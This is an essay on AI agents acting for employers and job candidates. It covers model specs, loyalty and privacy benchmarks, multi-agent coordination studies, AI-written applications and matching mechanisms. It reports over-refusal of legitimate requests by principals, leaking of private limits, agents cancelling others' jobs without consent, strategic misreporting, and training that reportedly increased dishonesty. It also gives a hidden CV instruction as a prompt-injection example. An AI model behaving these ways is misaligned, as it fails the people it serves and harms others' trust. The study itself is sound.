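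Models can also bring in assumptions about who matters. In one variation, the researchers usually gave the most authority to somebody with a junior job title and told the model that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models followed the rule as well as before, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5 scored 6.7 points lower. An employer that sets the weights should therefore check that the agent isn't weighting people by seniority instead.

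A model can get a high privacy score by refusing too much. GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked confidential information, but it served authorised users badly. Privacy tended to get worse as conversations went on. For example, Claude-Sonnet-5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

To test the effect of having several people present, the researchers reran these conversations with only one person talking to the model. GPT-5.2's score for serving authorised users rose from 60 to 99.5. But when the attacker was alone with the model, it leaked protected information in 32% of conversations, compared with none when legitimate users were also present. Claude-Sonnet-4.5 protected information better when it faced the attacker alone. Adding people to a conversation can evidently make an agent safer or less safe, so a vendor has to test its own system.

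Scheduling meetings was the hardest task, and even GLM-5.3 failed a fifth of the time. Some models agreed a time before asking everyone when they were free. In another control, a single organiser answered for all the participants, with their calendars unchanged, and success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models tested. More of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping track of several people than from the scheduling itself.

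The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because language models played the users in the privacy and meeting tests. When a weaker model played the users, success at arranging meetings fell by 3 to 28 points. Yang and colleagues describe the results as a snapshot, and newer models may well do better. They also warn against copying the benchmark's ranking by seniority, which could reinforce existing power inequalities. They would rather base authority on a written policy about ownership, delegation and consent, and let users contest the agent's decisions.

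### A candidate who talks to the employer's agent

Omar, Petra and Rosa are all principals. Samir, the candidate who receives the offer, isn't, though the offer probably affects him more than it affects any of them. Suppose the employer's recruiting assistant discusses pay with him. The employer is willing to pay €50,000 and has told the assistant to start at €44,000. Samir's gains aren't in the weighted sum, so the assistant has no reason to offer more than the minimum he will accept. The rules can still protect him, just as discrimination law can protect applicants whom a vendor's software screens for employers.

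AI companies publish some rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's guidance for its models, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers, who build products on the models, and then those from users. Text that a model merely reads, such as a quoted document, has no authority.

Under this ranking, Samir's position depends on how his words reach the model. If he chats with the assistant himself, he is a user, and it should do what he asks unless that conflicts with instructions from OpenAI or the employer that set it up. If Omar pastes in Samir's CV, Samir has no authority, and a hidden line telling the model to rank him first should have no effect. Being a user is therefore a much weaker position than being someone whose interests the system exists to serve.

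OpenAI revised the guidance in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and that minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. On a natural reading, both values cover Samir even when he appears only as a name on a CV.

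The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and found the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged. The top-level rules, which no employer can override, now put more emphasis on keeping personal information private and obeying the law. That should help a candidate whose employer wants the assistant to discriminate illegally. But OpenAI moved the principle that the assistant should control and communicate side effects from the top level to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though it may make little practical difference.

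Anthropic's guidance has a similar hierarchy. In a Lawfare podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss Claude's Constitution, which Anthropic uses in training its models. Askell works on Claude's character at Anthropic. The constitution's principals are Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. It relies more on virtue and practical judgement than on rigid rules, whereas Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's values as principles and rules of action. Claude's treatment of someone outside the hierarchy therefore probably depends more on its judgement of the particular case. Judgement can cover situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but an employer or a candidate will find it harder to predict than rules.

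Newsroom America describes OpenAI's value of honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This applies fairly clearly to Samir's pay. The assistant can keep the employer's limit confidential, but it shouldn't tell him that €44,000 is the most the employer would pay. Care is harder to apply, because attending to Samir's circumstances doesn't settle how to weigh his rent against Petra's budget. An employer's assistant could be honest and considerate with him and still never suggest that he ask for €50,000.

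## A separate AI agent for each side

Samir could have his own agent. He would tell it the lowest pay he would accept, and it would look up what similar jobs pay and ask for €50,000. The employer's assistant would still work for the employer. On this view, each person should have an agent that works only for them, as each party to a lawsuit has a lawyer, and no system should weigh the two sides against each other.

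An agent with one principal has a clear duty, so it is easier to tell when it has failed. If Samir's agent settles for €44,000 when it could have got €50,000, it has done a bad job. If an agent that serves both sides settles on €44,000, its maker can say it was balancing Samir's wishes against Petra's budget, and Samir has no way to check.

Separate agents can also keep each side's information private. Suppose Samir would accept €42,000 if he had to. He would be unwise to tell the employer's assistant, but he can tell his own agent if it keeps the figure private. The employer can likewise tell its own agent that it would pay up to €50,000. People who can speak freely will tell an agent more, and it can then look for better deals, such as a lower salary for a four-day week.

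A shared agent that knew both limits would have to pick a salary between them. The weights in its formula would influence how the two sides divided that €8,000, and Samir might never learn what those weights were. Nobody has to set such weights when each side has its own agent.

When each side has its own agent, bargaining power becomes a problem. A large employer can pay for a better model, has records of many earlier negotiations, and can usually wait longer than somebody who is behind on the rent. Candidates may also struggle to buy an agent legally, because selling them one might break the ILO's ban on charging workers in countries that have ratified it.

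In the six-party example, loyal agents that bargained well would probably reach assignment 1, the stable one. Ana's agent would approach X, X's agent would accept, and neither agent would have reason to consider Ben. Someone who cares most about total welfare, or about Chloe, would prefer a different assignment and can't rely on loyal agents alone to produce it.

### What happened when both sides started using AI

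Candidates already use AI to write and send applications, and employers use it to filter them. Most figures on the number of applications come from companies that sell hiring products. The recruiting firm Ashby counts roughly 291 applications per hire, compared with about 100 in early 2021 (Walker, 2026, *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*). Workday reports a median of 69 applicants per filled role, up from 58 a year earlier (Past the Bots, 2026, *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)*). LinkedIn's chief executive says applications have risen 30% since before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Joveo, a recruitment advertising company, found up to nine times as many applicants per job in 2025 as in November 2022, but no real increase for licensed jobs tied to one place.

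These companies have different customers and count different things, so their figures are better evidence of a rise than of its size. AI probably isn't the only cause, since people also apply for more jobs when hiring is slow. But some employers receive more applications than anyone could read. In one experiment in *Better Together*, a single advertisement for a junior web developer drew 34,493 applications. Indeed's chief executive describes the job market as stuck in a "vicious cycle" (Fore, 2026, *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a ‘vicious cycle’*).

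The problem is older than generative AI. *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring* (Bagga and Mann, 2026) reports that US unemployment spells have nearly doubled in length since the 1990s. This fits the paper's model, in which easier contact makes employers choosier.

AI has also changed what employers can learn from an application. Writing a letter for a particular job used to take effort, so a tailored letter signalled that the applicant was able and interested. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines this signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for coding jobs with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, on a site where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring,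 because it predicted who would complete the job. After language models became common, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market with no written signal. Employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before, because lower pay made up for weaker work. The shift was large partly because ratings and other profile information explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. An employer that can check degrees and references would probably lose less without the written signal.

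*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines what happened after the same site launched a one-click letter-writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailored letters and replies from employers fell by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which letters had used it. Employers paid more attention to workers' reputation scores instead, which favours established workers over newcomers. The correlation between those scores and replies rose by 22%.

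Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of interviews or hires, or in wages, during the first five months. Employers can make the same number of hires while choosing worse people, so this result doesn't refute the simulation. But steady wages suggest that the real effect was smaller, at least at first.

Better cover letters may not even help the people who send them. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad et al., 2026) reports field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that have little influence on recruiters.

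Employers' use of AI can waste candidates' time in the same way. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which an online labour market offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job advertisement. Those employers were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of matches didn't rise. The extra advertisements came from employers who were less serious about hiring, and candidates found it harder to tell these advertisements from the rest.

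The two sides' tools can also interact. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that language models screening résumés favoured those they had written over others of the same quality, a tendency called *AI self-preferencing*. A candidate could therefore gain by guessing which model the employer uses and using it to write their résumé. Simple changes, such as different instructions or a majority vote among several models, greatly reduced the effect.

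In most of these cases, the tools did what their users wanted. Each applicant had a reason to send more and better-looking applications, and each employer had a reason to filter them more harshly. A loyal agent would have the same reasons, and no reason to hold back for the sake of other applicants. Still, help with writing can be useful. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) cites a study in which a writing aid that didn't generate text increased hiring by making résumés clearer.

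### One coordinator or one agent each

Agents that act for different people also have to deal with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well they do this in 77 scenarios, using up to five models. In one version of each scenario, a single coordinator served everybody. In another, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other.

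The scenarios covered four settings in which people share something scarce. In three of them, researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing, programmers shared the machines that test software changes before a release, and patients shared a clinic's calendar. The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible result in these three. For the clinic, success means booking the urgent patient in time and finding a new slot for the patient whose appointment was moved.

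| Setting | Model | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 30% | 64% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 32% |
| Software release | Claude Opus 5 | 81% | 92% |
| Software release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 84.3% |
| Clinic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.3% | 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, a group shared a food order or a booking, and one member made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

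Much of the gap seems to come from poor coordination. When the number of people sharing the computing budget rose from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Opus 5's agents never cancelled or cut back another person's jobs without consent. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models did so about four to seven times per run, and the runs in which this happened usually scored higher than the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if selfishness were the main problem.

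In the group orders, somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But in a third to a half of cases, that agent committed to the order before the message reached it. When the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they simply ran them again.

The clinic's agents, run on Opus 5, were too reluctant to move routine appointments and often booked urgent patients for a later day instead. After the researchers told them to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives, and book before ending the call, the team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. This shows that a team can close the gap with the coordinator without changing whom each agent serves. It doesn't show that separate agents are better, because the coordinator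 apparently didn't receive these instructions and might have improved too.

For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. When they told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of 16 did not. Each person still had a separate agent, but the leader weighed one person's jobs against another's, which having separate agents was supposed to avoid.

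None of the four settings is a hiring market. The competing requests leave room for compromise, whereas two candidates can't share a job. Patients have no reason to hide how ill they are from a coordinator, while Samir has a good reason to hide the lowest salary he would take. In the first three settings, the researchers also judged each arrangement by the result for the whole group. A researcher whose jobs the coordinator dropped might still have preferred a separate agent.

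### Loyalty under pressure

Samir's agent is useful to him only if it stays loyal when the employer pressures it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests 13 models in conversations where an agent deals with another party on its principal's behalf. In the main example, the principal is a seller who asks $15,000 for a car, would accept $12,000 and would refuse anything below $11,500. The agent fails if it reveals the minimum, gives in to an ultimatum, or hints that the seller is in a hurry. It also fails if it is so guarded that it refuses requests from the seller, such as a request to summarise the seller's notes.

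Nine models each harmed their principal's interests in at most 19.5% of conversations. GLM-4.6 did so in 46%, and GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B in 54–75%. Those last three rarely leaked anything, and almost all their failures were refusals of legitimate requests. The nine better models refused such requests in 14% of conversations and leaked information in 12%. On test cases that Li and Shi held back until later, these models leaked information in 18% of conversations and gave away a private limit in 9%. Giving away a private limit would be a serious fault in Samir's agent, because the employer needs to hear his minimum only once.

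Making an agent more guarded had drawbacks. Li and Shi wrote rules for the agent, such as treating the other party as an unverified stranger and never offering the principal's actual limit. The rules didn't help the three models that already refused too much. They also led an agent to mistake its own principal for the stranger in nine of 12 test conversations, though labelling each message with its sender cut this to three. When Li and Shi trained smaller models to behave this way, further training tended to reduce one kind of failure while increasing the other.

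Anthropic reported that training Claude Opus 4.7 to resist hostile agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. It dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. If toughness and honesty conflict in this way, giving both sides tough agents could leave each side less able to believe the other.

Many of the models in the test are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But the opposing party was always a language model, and an experienced recruiter might find ways to apply pressure that it didn't. Li works at Pine AI, which sells agents that handle disputes and negotiate bills for consumers. The company therefore has an interest in the subject, though the results do little to promote such products.

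### Markets made up of agents

Loyal agents also have to find each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for businesses, questioned the businesses' agents and made deals. Results came close to the best possible only when search worked ideally, and they got much worse as the market grew. The customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

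Employers whose agents dealt with these candidates' agents would have good reason to rush their offers, as hospitals did before the Match. However, the simulation leaves out much of the competition in hiring, because a business can usually serve many customers.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, included that competition. They set up markets with five agents on each side, each of which could match with only one agent on the other side. One version had job seekers and companies, another had students and high schools, and a third had parents and nurseries. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers repeated every combination 100 times.

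In some markets, the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, either with partners the program picked at random or with partners the job seekers' agents chose. In other markets, each job seeker's agent submitted one ranking, and a fixed procedure such as deferred acceptance produced the matching.

Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of runs in every combination. Negotiation with random partners did so in at most 60%. When agents chose their partners, the rate was mostly below 70%, although it reached 99% or 100% in a few combinations. So agents can sometimes reach a stable matching by negotiating, but deferred acceptance was far more reliable.

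The agents were also more honest than people under deferred acceptance. In the two markets that allow a close comparison, 95% submitted their true rankings, compared with about 55% of human participants in an earlier experiment. The agents seem to have understood better than people that the proposing side gains nothing by lying. Under another procedure, which rewards clever misreporting, many agents misreported and often got better matches as a result. A platform that expects AI agents therefore needs rules that can withstand strategic misreporting.

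Two features of the study limit how far its results apply to hiring. First, every agent knew everybody's preferences, whereas real candidates and employers have to discover even their own. Second, the agents were less honest, and their matchings less efficient, when the researchers described the market as one for jobs instead of school or nursery places. The preferences were identical, so the difference came from the wording alone, and Hoshino and colleagues trace it mainly to GPT-5.2.

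### Loyal agents that report to neutral rules

A compromise would give each person a loyal agent but have the agents report to a neutral program with published rules. Hoshino and colleagues' results are the best evidence for this design, since fixed rules produced better matchings than free negotiation in most cases. It could also reduce the failures that Li and Shi found, because an agent that sends a private ranking to a program has no opponent to pressure it or get it to reveal secrets. In *Worse Together*, a simple rule that made agents read their messages before paying worked better than leaving them to coordinate on their own.

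Even if each side has its own agent, somebody still has to choose the matching rule. In the six-party example, stability, total welfare and Nash welfare each lead to a different assignment. Publishing the rule and its weights lets Chloe see why she ended up at Z and argue for a different rule. But loyal agents would also work against any rule if their principals could get a better result, as Ana's would if the program sent her anywhere but X.

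No stable matching procedure can make honest ranking the best strategy for everyone on both sides. Hoshino and colleagues didn't test whether the companies' agents would lie, because only the job seekers' agents submitted rankings to the procedures.

Pay is harder still, because each agent can gain by misstating its side's limit. Suppose Samir's agent and the employer's agent each send a limit to a program, which sets his salary halfway between them if a deal is possible. Honest limits of €42,000 and €50,000 would give him €46,000. If his agent claims he won't accept less than €48,000, he gets €49,000. But if the employer's agent also claims it can't go above €44,000, the limits no longer overlap and Samir loses a job that both sides wanted him to have. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when neither side can be sure a deal is possible, no voluntary procedure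 can remove both sides' incentive to lie and also reach every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

A neutral program also needs reliable information about candidates, which AI-written applications make harder to get. Qian and Yu analyse this problem. In their model, getting the job is worth 1 to an applicant, whose expected gain from applying is

q − c((r − x)/θ)

Here q is the chance of getting the job, x is an ability the employer can't observe, and r is the level of that ability the application suggests. θ (theta) measures how easily the applicant can exaggerate, for example with AI. The function c gives the cost of exaggerating, which is zero if r is no higher than x.

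Suppose c squares the number in brackets, and the employer hires anyone whose application suggests an ability of 7. Tara has an ability of 6 and a θ of 2, so her cost of applying is (1/2)², or 0.25, and applying is worthwhile. Uri has an ability of 3. If his θ is also 2, his cost is (4/2)², or 4, and he doesn't apply. But if a much better AI tool raises his θ to 8, his cost falls to (4/8)², or 0.25, the same as Tara's, and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

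The best rule for choosing hires is the one that yields the most value from them after subtracting what applicants spend on exaggeration. Qian and Yu proved that as θ varies more among people with the same credentials, this rule comes ever closer to ignoring applications and choosing by credentials and work history alone. The employers Cui and colleagues studied turned to reputation scores, a shift in the direction the model predicts.

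To capture the small gain that remains, Qian and Yu propose two tracks, with rules that the employer announces in advance. People with strong credentials get the job without writing anything. Some of the others can qualify by meeting a demanding standard. If nobody's θ is above 8, a standard of 12 would keep Uri out, because meeting it would cost him (9/8)², or about 1.27, which is more than the job is worth. Somebody with Tara's ability and the best tools would apply, because their cost would be only (6/8)², or about 0.56. But Tara herself has a θ of 2, so her cost would be 9. The second track therefore helps able people only if they also have excellent tools.

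The model assumes that, among people with the same credentials, skill at polishing an application does not predict skill at the job. That is plausible for surgeons, as Qian and Yu suggest, but much less so for a job that consists largely of getting good work out of AI. In the model, an employer that ignores the burden on applicants also has no reason to stop demanding letters that have become useless, so a platform that published the rules might have to limit what employers can ask for.

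An inexpensive extra test could help people like Tara. Qian and Yu describe a 2026 model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which employers reject good candidates who lack experience when applications become less informative, and such a test gives those candidates a chance again. The employer would have to make sure that the candidate took the test without an agent's help.
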